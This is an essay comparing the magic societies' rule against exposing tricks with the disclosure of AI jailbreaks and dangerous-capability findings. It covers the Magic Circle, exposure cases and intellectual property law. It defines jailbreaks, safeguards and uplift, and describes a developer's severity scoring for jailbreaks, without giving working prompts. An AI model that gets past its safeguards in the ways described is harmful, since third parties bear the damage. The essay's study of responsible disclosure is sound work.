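# Magicians' rule against exposure and the publication of jailbreaks and dangerous AI findings

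## What do a magician's secret and a jailbreak have in common?

Magicians teach one another how their tricks work but keep that knowledge from the public, and societies such as the Magic Circle in London forbid their members to reveal it. People who study AI models face a similar choice about what to disclose. Some find jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to give help that its developer built it to refuse. Others discover that a model has a dangerous ability nobody knew about. In either case, they must decide whom to tell, how much, and when. Magicians have argued about such decisions for more than a century, computer security specialists for decades, and AI developers for only a few years.

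### Effect, method and exposure

A trick has an effect, which is what the audience sees, and a method, which is how the magician does it. When a coin vanishes from a closed fist, the vanishing is the effect, and the method may be that the coin never went into the fist. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Smith and Kirley, 2021) describes the effect a little more precisely, as what the magician makes the audience believe, and notes that magicians reliably deceive people who fully expect to be deceived.

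A magic trick works only while its method stays hidden. In *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection*, Kuhn, Caffaratti and colleagues (2014) classify the ways magicians steer what spectators notice, remember and conclude. If spectators become aware of the steering, they write, "the impossible becomes possible, and the magic disappears". They also quote an even stricter standard from the Spanish magician Arturo de Ascanio, that secrets should be "not shown, not known to exist, not even suspected".

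Exposure means revealing a method to people who are not trying to learn magic. The standard case is a television programme that shows viewers how an illusion works. According to an article in the arts magazine *Cabinet* (2007), magicians fear television in particular because a viewer can learn a secret there by accident, whereas finding it in the specialist literature takes intent and curiosity. Exposure can also happen by mistake, and *To Expose Or Not To Expose* (Rappert, 2023) includes the case of a performer who handles a trick so badly that the method shows.

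Teaching passes on the same information to people who want to practise the art. The Magic Circle lets its members publish secrets in books wholly devoted to the study of magic. Rappert (2022) relied partly on that allowance when he printed full instructions for one card trick in *Performing Deception*, and he also wanted to invite the reader to become a student of magic, not only a spectator. Anyone can download the book for free, so classing the instructions as teaching rather than exposure means guessing who will bother to read them.

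Copying another performer's act is a different offence from exposure. The professional magicians interviewed in the Finnish study *Expertise among professional magicians* worried about colleagues who take tricks, or whole programmes, without acknowledgement. This harms the inventor but reveals nothing to the public. *IP Policy Is Tricky* (2007) summarises a paper by Jacob Loshin on why the law gives magicians little help. Copyright covers the patter but not the idea of the trick, trade secrecy fits badly with a trick that thousands of people watch, and a patent obliges the inventor to disclose the method. Magicians therefore rely on their own norms, one against exposure and another against plagiarism. The same two wrongs exist in AI research. Someone who passes off a colleague's discovery as their own cheats the colleague, while someone who posts it where any criminal can use it may endanger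 strangers, even if they credit the discoverer.

### Jailbreaks and the language of disclosure

A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as a filter that blocks requests to write ransomware. Anthropic described several layers of safeguards in 2026, when it returned its model Claude Fable 5 to service. It trains the model to behave safely, limits who has access, monitors use afterwards, and runs classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

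A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards, such as a wording that gets the model to write the ransomware. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request, so the same wording would also produce, for example, spyware and a plan to sabotage a water plant. Breadth matters to Anthropic partly because serious harm often takes several steps, and a broad jailbreak is more likely to work for all of them.

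Getting past a safeguard does not prove that the model produced anything dangerous. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many harmless requests too, accepting false alarms in exchange for a wide safety margin. The important measure is uplift, meaning what a person can do with a method or model that they could not do with tools already available. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the uplift would have been large. Finding the same flaw with a jailbroken model today provides no uplift, because every security scanner detects it.

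A dangerous capability finding shows that an AI model can do, or has discovered, something that could cause serious harm. For example, a model might find software flaws in a test that only a handful of top experts could have found. Nobody has to defeat a safeguard to make such a finding, and the developer's own staff may well make it first.

Most of the remaining terms come from computer security, and one imaginary case illustrates them. A researcher finds a flaw in the software that hospitals use to schedule operations.

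- Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), she tells the maker of the software first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period.
- The embargo is the limited period in which those who know of the flaw agree not to publish it, for instance the ninety days that she gives the maker to write a patch.
- A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders like her for reporting flaws, often on condition that they keep quiet.
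- If a stranger finds the same flaw independently in the sixth week, that is a rediscovery, and her silence no longer keeps it from him.
- Vetted disclosure would give the full method only to people whom someone has checked, such as the hospitals' own security teams, while everyone else gets a general warning or nothing.

### A secret that has to circulate

Magicians and AI researchers both work with methods that lose value or become more dangerous as more people learn them, but that practitioners need in order to learn, test and improve. Graham Jones, an anthropologist who spent two years among the magicians of Paris, told MIT News that concealment is what makes a secret, but that a secret has value only if its holders share it to some extent. If magicians taught nobody, their craft would die with them. A magician who wants credit for an invention also has to reveal it to colleagues before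 one of them comes up with something similar. Peter Nardi, a sociologist and amateur magician, said in the same article that performers bond by sharing secrets but also hold some back because they have a living to make.

AI developers also have reasons both to share jailbreaks and to keep them secret. They can't fix a weakness they don't know about, and they need real attacks to test new safeguards, so Anthropic invites outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. But its draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks also treats circulation as a danger, and one of the scale's four scores measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore make it more severe, even if the prompt is unchanged.

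It is hard to say how much more serious. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) measured the complexity of jailbreak attempts in real conversations with chatbots and found that users were "stuck" at a certain level, while the assistants' answers grew less toxic over time. If ordinary users do not invent sophisticated jailbreaks, academic research may be the only source of them, and one published breakthrough could spread quickly and upset a balance that currently favours defenders. I would put limited weight on the claim that research is the only source, because the data cover everyday use. We can learn little from them about skilled attackers who avoid leaving such traces, or about jailbreaks that one AI model writes against another.

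The evidence that knowledge spoils a trick is also weaker than magicians tend to assume. In *Magic for the mind's eye*, participants rated how magical they found a series of tricks and said whether they had any idea what the secret might be. Those with no idea generally gave higher ratings, but the relationship was weak, and quite a few people who thought they had an idea still rated the trick highly. A full explanation might spoil a trick more than a hunch does, though.

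### Where the likeness stops

If a magician's secret gets out, audiences lose some pleasure and performers may lose work. Keeping a jailbreak secret protects third parties, who usually don't know the secret exists, such as the patients of a hospital that an attacker might otherwise lock out of its records.

The people kept from the secret differ just as much. Audiences generally accept that they are being deceived, as Rappert observes. Most come to be fooled, so they have a reason not to look for the method. An attacker has no such reason and a strong incentive to keep looking. Learning the method also helps an attacker more. A spectator who learns how a card trick works still cannot perform it without practice, whereas some jailbreaks need little skill once a person has the instructions. Anthropic's scale has a separate score for this.

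Disclosure can also help defenders, a benefit with no close counterpart in most magic. Security specialists have long held that defenders gain more than attackers from published reports of software flaws, because they learn what to fix. An embargo on such a report can end when the flaw is patched, whereas the rule against exposing magic has no natural end because a magician has no patch to wait for. Some jailbreaks fall in between. Anthropic allows for cases that exploit a fundamental capability of the model and will take a long time to fix.

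### Who has compared them

Brian Rappert, the sociologist whose writing on exposure appears above, is the scholar who comes closest to working on both subjects. According to the University of Exeter's *Professor Brian Rappert* page, much of his research takes place among police, security and diplomatic communities, where disclosure and concealment are major concerns. He has published for two decades on biological weapons and on dual-use research, which can be used for both good and harm. *Statecrafting ignorance* (2011) is about secrecy in the negotiations that led to the 2008 ban on cluster bombs.

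Rappert's interest in magic goes back to a talk in a Nottingham pub in 2002. A magician performed mind-reading and spoon-bending tricks, then explained how he had done each one. After the interval he told the audience that those explanations were false and gave new ones. Rappert later began to doubt the second set as well. He took up conjuring about fifteen years after the talk and joined the Magic Circle in 2021. The University of Exeter's *Magicians don't mind sharing the secrets behind tricks* describes him as using magic to show how disclosure and concealment figure in everyday life and international relations. He and the psychologist Gustav Kuhn have also tried to work out what exposure is. *Toward a Theory of Exposure* (Rappert and Kuhn, 2024) notes that professional magicians rarely consider this question at length.

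Other researchers have applied ideas from magic to computing and security, but they borrow magicians' methods of deception, not their rule against exposure. Masters and colleagues use these methods to model what a human observer will wrongly infer from a series of actions. *'Breaking' the Magician's Code* (2022), an article in the magic magazine VANISH, mentions a project that teaches artificial agents magicians' deceptions for use in cyber security. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, has looked at how magicians' ways of influencing an audience might be useful in national security. Work on AI disclosure, such as *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), takes its precedents from computer security.

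Before this report, nobody appears to have directly compared magicians' norms on exposure with the disclosure of jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities. But some hackers have cited the saying that a magician never reveals her secrets as a reason to keep software flaws from the companies that could fix them, since a flaw is useful to an intruder only until the patch comes out.

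## How do magicians teach methods without telling the public?

Magicians guard some secrets more closely than others. Anyone can buy a simple trick for a few dollars, a committed amateur can learn a great deal from books and clubs, and inventors show their newest methods only to people they choose.

### Three kinds of secret and what they cost

Jacob Loshin's paper on magicians' norms, *Secrets Revealed* (2007), sorts magic into popular, common and proprietary. *The Effects of Exposure on the Ecology of the Magic Industry* (Sherlock, 2015) describes each kind from a working magician's point of view.

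Popular magic is the kind sold in children's magic sets and in five-dollar packets at magic shops. It is cheap and takes almost no skill. *Intellectual Property Among Magicians* (Salmon, 2007) quotes Loshin, who calls its easy availability a form of misdirection. People who want a secret get a cheap one, and the valuable ones stay safe. But cheap tricks also draw people into magic. Most professional magicians first encountered magic as small children, through a show, a trick or a book, and some went on to learn the secrets the packets were supposed to distract them from. Cheap tricks also distract only the idly curious, so they would not stop an attacker who is looking for a jailbreak.

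Common magic is the largest category. Hobbyists and full-time professionals learn it from books, videos and journals, and at club meetings and conventions. Learning it mostly takes time, first to find the right material and then to master it. Some of it also has to be learned from other magicians. Sherlock quotes the illusion designer Jim Steinmeyer, who advises anyone who wants to understand magic to get past the beginners at the magic shop and approach the old professionals in the corner. They talk in a sort of shorthand about details such as the exact moment when a past master "accidentally" dropped a handkerchief, or the bend of a thumb before a shuffle, so a stranger who overheard them would probably learn very little.

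Proprietary magic is the newest and most deceptive material. Its inventors share it selectively, and they usually expect others to ask permission before building or performing it. Sherlock's own purchase shows that getting permission can take years of contact as well as money. As a teenager he rang and emailed Steinmeyer with questions he now calls naive. He interviewed Steinmeyer in 2010, while still a student, and the next year flew to Los Angeles to tell him he wanted to perform one of his original illusions. In 2012 Steinmeyer invited him to commission a new one, Grand Larceny. Sherlock paid him a royalty for the performing rights, then paid for the materials and labour of a builder Steinmeyer had picked. The finished illusion reached Minneapolis that May.

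Without such an acquaintance, a buyer may have to pay for a trick without knowing whether it is worth the price. A reader's comment under *IP Policy Is Tricky* recalls a story that the British television magician Paul Daniels told in interviews. Daniels paid about £10,000 for a trick before he had seen it, because the seller knew that one look would reveal the method to him. Daniels then kept the trick out of his television and stage shows so that other magicians could not copy it. The story is second-hand, but anyone who sells secrets faces the same problem, because showing a buyer that a secret is worth having may reveal it.

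The borders between Loshin's categories are vague, as the same blog post points out. The American duo Penn and Teller have performed the old cups-and-balls trick with transparent cups, and they remain in good standing with other magicians. Loshin could reply that they gave away only popular magic, but if magicians can classify a secret that way after it has been revealed, the categories can be made to fit any case. They work better as a description of what it takes to learn a method than as a rule about which methods a magician may reveal.

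### Learning from other magicians

Magicians' training is almost entirely informal, according to the Finnish interview study *Expertise among professional magicians*. Olli Rissanen and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 148 known magicians in Finland, asking which colleagues they rated highly as performers, and 81% replied. The researchers then interviewed sixteen experts, most of them from the top of that ranking, for one to three and a half hours each.

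The sixteen magicians had typically discovered magic at about seven and begun deliberate practice at about thirteen. They practiced for eleven years on average before turning professional at around twenty-four. Magic has hardly any schools, and they had learned from books, videos, clubs, lectures and the occasional workshop or short course. Three in four had a mentor or master, who mattered most at the beginning. Between them they named 127 people who had influenced their careers.

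Rissanen and colleagues call this a community of practice, a term they take from Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger. It means a group that learns a craft by practising it together, in which newcomers start with minor roles and take on more central ones as they become more capable. Their study found that junior magicians gain advanced knowledge only after building trust with practising magicians. Graham Jones observed something similar in France, where newcomers win trust by showing skill, according to MIT News.

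Together, these accounts suggest a typical route. A child gets a magic set and wants to know more. In her early teens she starts to practise from books and videos, and she joins a club where older members watch her perform and tell her what gave the trick away. One of them becomes her mentor. As she improves, he shows her things he would not have shown a beginner, and he sees how she treats a small secret before he trusts her with a bigger one. Eventually she invents something she can trade. Christian Girard, a French illusionist who came up with using reversible images on playing cards, passed his innovations to prominent magicians and got credit for them.

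The Finnish evidence comes from successful magicians remembering how they succeeded, so it doesn't show how many beginners looked for a mentor and never found one. The sixteen also said little about their tricks, even though the interviewer was a magician. The researchers attribute this partly to the secretive culture of magic and partly to professionals thinking more about the whole show than about any single trick. *Expertise in magicians* (Kuhn, Pailhes and Cole, 2025) also describes a body of knowledge that passes through journals, books, conventions and mentors, so these channels are not unique to Finland.

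### Exams, auditions and members' libraries

Most formal checks take place when someone applies to join a magicians' society. The Magic Circle requires applicants to be at least eighteen and asks for a joining fee and the names and membership numbers of a proposer and a seconder. The applicant must have known both members for at least a year, according to *The Magic Circle (organisation)*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. An interview follows, which Rowland, a member, describes as a way to establish how much magic the candidate already knows.

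Candidates then take an exam. The Magic Circle's *Guide to Examinations* calls for an act of eight to twelve minutes in front of three examiners. A bell rings after ten minutes, and the examiners stop anyone still performing at twelve. With the agreement of the Council, the society's governing body, a candidate may instead write a thesis of at least 4,000 words containing some original research. The Council decides who has passed and votes on every application.

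For discretion, the society relies on the two members who vouch for the applicant and on a promise that every applicant makes, with penalties up to expulsion for breaking it. The exam does not test whether a candidate can keep a secret. The guide says that very few candidates have failed it for lack of magical ability, and that most weaknesses lie in presentation and patter. Applicants also have to declare relevant criminal convictions, a check meant to protect people rather than methods, and The Magic Circle's *Criminal Convictions and Safeguarding Declaration* warns that leaving one out can lead to refusal.

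Still, the exam probably protects secrets indirectly. A candidate has to perform more than tricks that work by themselves, and few people who are only curious how a coin vanished will spend weeks rehearsing an act to find out.

Under the Magic Circle's *Rules* (2025), the Council can also admit an apprentice without a proposer or seconder if it thinks the person is fit to join and able to pass the exam within a year. Apprentices may not tell the public that they belong, and they normally lose their place if they have not qualified by the end of the year. The president selects the full members of the senior Inner Magic Circle, of whom there may be no more than 300. The Young Magicians Club takes ten- to eighteen-year-olds at any level of skill for £30 a year, and at eighteen they can apply to the Magic Circle at a reduced rate.

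The Magic Castle, the Hollywood clubhouse of the Academy of Magical Arts, has separate memberships for magic enthusiasts and magicians. According to the Academy's *Membership*, anyone over twenty-one can apply as an associate if a current member sponsors them, and the Academy also offers classes to adults who want to learn. Magician members have to audition, and their sponsor must be a magician member who has already seen the act. They get access to the library and the magicians-only lectures. *Embracing The Illusion*, an applicant's account published by SlashFilm, describes six nervous people practising card flourishes in a waiting room until a committee of master magicians called them down one by one.

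Other societies ask for less. The British Ring, the British branch of the International Brotherhood of Magicians, requires two years' sincere interest in magic and a promise never to break the code of ethics, according to its *Membership* page. Under *Memberships*, a magicians' club in Hull asks prospective members to come to a couple of club nights, chat with the committee, and perform a short "initiation". The members then vote anonymously, and in a small club they have at least met the applicant.

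The Magic Circle (2022) has a library of more than 12,000 books, manuscripts and bound volumes of magazines, many of them out of print, and admits only members and genuine researchers to it. The Conjuring Arts Research Center in New York is more open. Its founder, Bill Kalush, wanted anyone to be able to come in and find the rarest material, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The Library for Magicians Is Taking Appointments* reports that members of the public may look through the books. The center also sells online access in levels. The silver level has over 750,000 pages, including books that authors and publishers released by special arrangement, and the gold level has more than a million. The main barriers there are money and the patience to search, which a determined outsider can overcome.

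Performers, inventors and dealers also debate the latest tricks on internet forums, according to TechRadar. Some forums open their discussions of method only to established users. This keeps out someone who has just watched a trick on television, but it is a weaker check than a club's because other users may know a regular contributor only by a screen name. Online video teaches sleight of hand better than printed descriptions do, but it also makes exposure easier.

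### Sharing with outsiders

Magicians sometimes teach people who are not magicians. The Magic Circle's stated aim is to oppose the wilful disclosure of secrets to anyone except magicians and "bona fide students and historians of magic". Some magicians have gone further and worked with people who had no plan to study magic.

Roger Kneebone, of Imperial College London, brought surgeons and magicians together in meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it or who else was there. Kneebone (2016), in *Performing Surgery*, compares a consultation between doctor and patient to close-up magic, a live performance for a very small audience. A magician at a restaurant table has to win the trust of strangers quickly, direct their attention, and influence how they remember the encounter. A surgeon about to operate on a conscious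 patient has to do much the same.

A surgeon can learn all this without finding out how a single card trick works, so the magicians could share what they knew about handling people and still keep their methods secret. The surgeons also had private work to share, since confidentiality and infection control keep most outsiders away from operations. Kneebone notes that the professional literature rarely describes how a surgical team behaves from day to day. Like magicians, surgeons learn mainly by taking part in a community of practice, beginning at its edge.

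The Chatham House Rule suits an exchange like this because it lets people talk more freely about their work. But it would do little for a magician who had disclosed a valuable method, because it hides who spoke and leaves everyone else free to use the information. The magician would need a separate promise from everyone in the room.

### The people kept out

The Magic Circle, founded in 1905, first admitted women in 1991. Earlier that year, an actress named Sophie Lloyd had passed its exam disguised as a man, Raymond Lloyd. Jenny Winstanley, a magician whom the society would not accept because she was a woman, devised the plan and trained Lloyd for the part. When the society changed its rule, the two women revealed what they had done, and the society expelled Lloyd for the deception. It apologised and reinstated her in 2025.

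Lloyd had fooled a society of amateur and professional magicians, which suggests that an interview and a twelve-minute act are a weak test of who an applicant is. The ban on women had not made the society's secrets safer either, since nothing suggests that women are more likely than men to expose a method. It had also deprived the society, for most of a century, of the ideas of every woman it turned away.

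Changing a rule does not necessarily change who joins or who feels welcome. A woman, Diane Zimmerman, founded the Magic Castle's Junior Society in 1974, but when Today reported on it, only one in 200 of the 3,000 children who had joined was a girl. For a doctoral dissertation, Dalila Ozier interviewed magicians in Los Angeles and observed them at work, and found that women and magicians of colour often have difficulty reaching the upper levels of the profession. Ozier traces this to an idea of "good magic" that favours straight white men. Carly Usdin, a queer newcomer to the Magic Castle, told LAist that it was "a space that's clearly not meant for me", and that this was part of the attraction.

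Informal teaching can make such barriers hard to see. An exam has published criteria, and a candidate who fails at the Magic Circle is entitled to a reason, but a teenager whom no mentor takes on gets no rejection letter and has nobody to appeal to. The Finnish researchers had a similar problem when choosing whom to interview. Few of the magicians were women, so the researchers deliberately added two. One was a rising star who excelled in national and international competitions, but she was at the edge of the network they had drawn from colleagues' nominations. Her professional contacts were separate from those of the other fifteen, which the researchers attributed to her having worked abroad. They would probably have missed her if they had relied only on her reputation among Finnish peers.

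## Why do magicians obey the rule against exposure?

A court would rarely stop a magician from posting a two-minute video that reveals what her colleagues taught her after she spent years winning their trust. Loshin argues that magicians instead restrain one another through norms, which do much of what law does in other trades. Magic societies have written down some of these norms, and magicians pass on others by word of mouth.

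### The written rules

The Magic Circle's Latin motto, *Indocilis Privata Loqui*, means roughly "not apt to disclose secrets". Under a rule whose wording members approved in 2018, the society's Council can act when it reasonably believes that a member may have disclosed a method "other than in circumstances specifically approved by Council". The Magic Circle's *Exposure Rule* (2018) sets out those circumstances, which include selling a trick on the understanding that the buyer will keep it secret. The rules apply only to members, as the same document states, so a stranger who exposes a trick has not broken a promise.

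The two big American societies, the International Brotherhood of Magicians (I.B.M.) and the Society of American Magicians, issued a joint ethics statement in 1993. Ethics Alarms' *The Strange World of Magic Ethics* (2017) quotes from it, and The British Ring (2021) prints the I.B.M.'s code in full. Members agree to oppose "wilful exposure to the public" of the principles of magic or the method behind any effect. They also agree to respect inventors' rights, use other people's creations only with permission, and discourage advertisements for tricks the seller has no right to sell. The remaining points cover interfering with another magician's show, misleading claims, conduct around children, and the care of animals.

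The rule covers only "wilful" exposure, so a performer who fumbles a trick does not break it. Under the International Brotherhood of Magicians' *Terms and Conditions* (2025), members also pledge not to "blatantly expose" a method for publicity, personal fame or promotion. That clause applies only to those motives, but the same pledge binds members to the whole code, so a member who explains a trick to strangers out of generosity still breaks the code.

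### Credit and copying

The unwritten norms Loshin describes, which Sherlock quotes in detail, cover credit and use as well as exposure. Whoever first publishes a trick or performs it prominently gets credit for inventing it. Others may publish improvements but should acknowledge the original.

Suppose an inventor finds a new way to make a borrowed ring appear inside a lemon. Until she shares, publishes or sells the method widely, nobody else may use it, even a rival who worked it out by watching her perform. Once magic shops sell the method, any magician may use it, although copying her story and staging without adapting them is bad form. If magicians forget the trick and someone finds it decades later in an old journal, other magicians should treat the finder as its inventor.

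Credit gives inventors a reason to share. A fan who attended a magicians' convention in Las Vegas wrote that the lecturers gave the entire pedigree of each move they demonstrated, and sometimes argued about it. His account is in a comment on *Intellectual Property and Magicians*, a post by the computer scientist Edward Felten on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The fan only had to pay the registration fee to attend, and nobody asked him to sign anything.

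Magicians break the norm against copying fairly often. The American magician Harry Kellar wanted the English performer Maskelyne's levitation trick. According to Ethics Alarms, he watched it through binoculars, slipped backstage to inspect the equipment, and then bought diagrams from one of Maskelyne's assistants. Kellar's reputation survived, and Sherlock calls him revered. More recently, Johnny Thompson, a Las Vegas magician and consultant, complained of "rampant stealing" in the industry.

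### Gossip, refusal and expulsion

In Loshin's account, as Boing Boing (2007) summarized it, magicians who expose tricks are "shamed and shunned" by other magicians. The shaming can start with a single remark. When Oscar Owen, who teaches magic online, posted a free lesson in an old coin vanish, the well-known magician Jeff McBride commented, "This is exposure and it kills magic". Magicians shared screenshots in their Facebook groups for days. One Ahead's *An Argument For Removing Secrecy* defends Owen by arguing that everybody's grandfather knows the trick. It is unclear whether the rebuke hurt Owen, since his lesson had 200,000 views.

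Shunning can be more effective. Sherlock tells of a comedy magician who sold a routine with linking coat hangers for about $100. A dealer in the Midwest began selling a copy and refused to stop, arguing that the comedian had not invented linking coat hangers. Jay Marshall, an elder of American magic, telephoned the dealer and said that he had been friends with both men but couldn't be friends with both at the moment. The dealer replied that he had two sets left and would never make another.

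Walter Blaney, an American illusionist and inventor, used his friends in a similar way. An English company, Illusions Plus, was selling a copy of one of his illusions, and its owner, James Antony, told him that no court in the world could stop it. Blaney said he did not intend to go to court. Instead, he told his many friends in the Magic Circle about the copy. Word spread, and by Blaney's account the company ended up in bankruptcy court, which put a stop to it.

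The story comes from an open letter that Blaney wrote in 2002, and Sherlock acknowledges that the bankruptcy may have been a coincidence. If the gossip did ruin Antony, it was because the magicians who heard it were his customers. A television network that sells exposure to the general public doesn't depend on magicians for its income. Blaney's success is therefore better evidence that magicians can punish copying than that they can punish exposure.

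Societies can add formal penalties. The Magic Circle can request an apology, publish a letter of censure, suspend a member for up to three years, or expel them. The Council needs the votes of three quarters of its members who have no conflict of interest. An expelled member may no longer wear the emblem, attend events or visit the headquarters.

In the International Brotherhood of Magicians, any member can file written charges against another, and a committee can fine, suspend or expel the offender. The society then normally prints a notice in its magazine, *The Linking Ring*, so that magicians in other cities learn about it. It also prints the names of applicants, and two objections are enough to send an application to the committee, according to the society's *Bylaws*.

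Punishing someone can also cost the punisher money. The illusion builder John Gaughan found that a German amusement park was using his creations and had obtained about half of them improperly. His income varied widely from project to project, and he asked whether it would be sane to turn away such a large client. Another designer, Daniel Summers, let an unlicensed European builder keep making poor copies of his apparatus in return for the full royalty.

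### David Devant's two resignations

David Devant was the Magic Circle's first president, in 1905 and 1906, and one of the most famous magicians in Britain. The society forced him out twice. Edwin Dawes, the Circle's historian and the chairman of its ethics committee, tells the story in *Rule 13* (2007).

In 1908 and 1909 Devant published a series, "Tricks for Everyone", in the *Royal Magazine*, and in 1910 the Circle made him resign. The decision split the society, which took him back in 1912. Illness forced him to retire in 1919, and by 1936 he was almost completely paralysed. He had written a book explaining the magic he had invented, and after the *Windsor Magazine* printed an article taken from it in December 1935, the Circle asked him to resign again.

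Devant defended himself in the *Sunday Express*. He said that the tricks were his own, so he did not think he had broken any rule, and that he owed it to posterity to pass them on before he died. He also argued that exposure was good for magic, provided it spared other people's new inventions, because it interested the public and forced performers to find new tricks. He thought the performer's artistry made a trick magical, rather than its mechanics.

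The Circle's rule against exposure applied to inventors too, so Devant's claim to own the tricks was no defence, though it would have been a good answer to a charge of plagiarism. At the time, the rule covered any secret whose publication the Council thought harmful to the art, the society, or people whose livelihood depended on knowledge that the public lacked. An inventor who publishes a method also gives it away on behalf of everyone else who performs the trick, and Devant had no right to give up their income along with his own.

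The Council upheld the rule "with the greatest regret". A year later, after Devant had moved into the Royal Home for Incurables in Putney, the Circle elected him an honorary life member, and he accepted. His case shows that the Circle would enforce its rule even against its most distinguished member, but that members were reluctant to make the punishment last.

### What the law protects

A patent can give the inventor of a new device about twenty years of exclusive rights, but the inventor must publicly describe the device well enough for a skilled person to build it. The patent stops others from making, using or selling the device, but not from explaining how it works. Horace Goldin lost a lawsuit over a cigarette advertisement that explained how he sawed a woman in half, because his own patent had already disclosed the method.

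Copyright can cover the patter and drama of a performance, but not the method. If an author publishes a book on how to build an illusion, copyright will not stop a reader from building it.

Trade secret law protects valuable information against people who steal it or break a confidence. David Copperfield's staff have had to agree in writing never to discuss his methods with "any other person, relative or friend", or face a severe fine. But the law does not protect against a rival who works out the method by watching the show. It also requires the owner to make an effort to keep the secret, so a magician who publishes a trick in a trade journal, or shares it informally among colleagues, is likely to lose protection. According to Loshin, the problem is that courts expect a firm to guard its secrets from competitors, whereas magicians share theirs with competitors and guard them from everyone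 else.

Inventors of tricks can struggle to stop even blatant copying. A magician named James told The World (2013) that Chinese websites were selling copies of his tricks for a third of the price, using his own photographs, videos and text. Sara Crasson, a lawyer and magician, said people in his position could do little. Copyright covers photographs and videos, so part of the difficulty was probably the cost of pursuing sellers abroad.

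The clearest success in court is *Teller v. Dogge*, decided in 2014. Teller, the silent half of Penn and Teller, has performed *Shadows* since the 1970s. In it, a lamp throws the shadow of a rose onto a screen, and when Teller cuts the shadow with a knife, the petals fall from the real rose. He registered the piece with the US Copyright Office in 1983 as a dramatic work. In 2012 Gerard Dogge, who performed under the name Bakardy, posted a video of his version on YouTube and offered to sell the method. Teller offered him money to stop, and sued when Dogge refused.

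Dogge argued that his secret was different from Teller's. The judge replied that the court would compare only what an audience could observe, so whether Dogge used Teller's method "or even real magic is irrelevant". Teller could therefore win without giving up his secret. The court banned Dogge's videos permanently and ordered him to pay $15,000 in damages, $30,000 in costs and $500,000 in legal fees. Without the award of legal fees, Teller might have spent far more on the case than he won in damages. Courts seldom award these fees in such cases, but Dogge had delayed this one for years.

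Teller's copyright protected the effect of *Shadows* but not the method, which the magicians' rule protects. If Dogge had posted a written explanation of how the trick works, without imitating the performance, the copyright would not have helped Teller.

### Felten's objection

Felten, responding to a draft of Loshin's paper, pointed out that the law does cover magic tricks. Most are new mechanisms or methods, which an inventor can patent. How they work is also valuable business information hidden from the audience, which makes it a natural trade secret. Markley also argues, in the law journal note *Hocus Pocus*, that trade secret law suits magicians best. Felten doubted that disclosing a method in a patent does much harm. Goldin's patent for sawing a person in half was issued in 1923, but hardly anybody has read it and magicians still perform the trick.

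Felten's argument is strong for a large illusion that one performer owns and a small crew operates under contract. It is weaker for a card move that hundreds of magicians have learned from one another, because they would have had to stop sharing it to keep it legally protected. Loshin, quoted by Sherlock, argues that stronger legal protection would discourage magicians from freely exchanging ideas, and that they might do better to invest in their own institutions than in lawyers. A patented secret can get out even if few people read the patent, as happened when a cigarette company revealed one in its advertising.

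Felten also doubted whether the magicians' system is good for anyone else. An unelected group decides who may learn certain things, and the public rarely finds out who the great inventors are. He wondered whether magic would improve faster if it were more open. One reader suggested academia as a model, since scholars also punish people who steal ideas but have no rule of secrecy. Magicians could in principle keep their norms about credit and drop the one against exposure.

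### Close-knit groups

In *Order Without Law* (1991), the Yale legal scholar Robert Ellickson described another group that rarely went to court, ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California. When stray cattle caused damage, they largely ignored the legal rules about who had to pay. A good neighbour fetched his animals and made up for the damage, and people kept a rough mental account of who owed whom a favour. If someone refused to cooperate, the others gossiped about him, and a few threatened his cattle.

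Ellickson concluded that members of a close-knit group tend to develop norms that serve their common welfare. In such a group, power is spread widely enough for members to punish one another, and they easily learn who has behaved badly. They also expect to keep dealing with each other. A rancher who won't pay for a neighbor's trampled garden may need that neighbor's help with a fence next spring.

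A magic club that meets every month fits this description well. The I.B.M. as a whole fits it less well, since it has members in 88 countries, most of whom will never meet. But it holds local monthly meetings in hundreds of cities, and its magazine can spread a member's reputation from one city to another. Felten was right to ask about the public because, under Ellickson's theory, a norm can serve a group's members well and still harm outsiders, who have no part in making it.

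### When keeping quiet pays

A member's choice can be written as an inequality. Let G be the gain from exposing a method, p the chance that other magicians identify who did it, and V the value of membership, including the bookings, new methods and company that come with good standing. If they cast out everyone they identify, exposure pays when

G > p × V

Here is an example with invented numbers. Anna is a part-time magician whose membership is worth £3,000 a year to her, mostly in bookings that colleagues pass on. She expects to perform for ten more years, so V is £30,000. If she explains a trick in a video under her own name, she has about a 90% chance of being identified, so her expected loss is £27,000. The video would earn her only £2,000, so she keeps quiet. She would reveal the same secret if a television producer offered her £40,000.

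Suppose she can post the video anonymously and cut the chance of identification to 5%. Her expected loss falls to £1,500, so the £2,000 video becomes worth making. For someone who has never joined a society and has no magician friends, V is zero, so any gain makes exposure worthwhile. Sherlock makes a similar point about outsiders who upload copied routines to the internet.

The gain from exposure may be growing. Inside Magic, a magic news site, complains that even established magicians have taken up the "apparently lucrative practice" of exposing effects that other people invented. Exposers may also lose less than in Anna's case, since a society can stop at a letter of censure or readmit an offender after two years, as the Circle did with Devant. David Ben, a lawyer and magician, told Sherlock that the stakes are so low that social pressure hardly matters, and that the high cost of building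 and performing large illusions protects most of them anyway.

The inequality also leaves out conscience. The illusion designer Jim Steinmeyer writes that magicians guard their secrets mainly to protect the audience, because the methods are simple and learning them is disappointing. A magician who believes this may refuse to expose a trick even if a mask would hide his identity. Devant believed the opposite. By 1936 he could no longer perform and did not expect to live long, so he would lose few bookings or new methods by leaving the Circle, and V was close to nothing in money terms. Yet Dawes describes him as wounded when the society asked him to leave.

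## When do magicians think revealing a method is justified?

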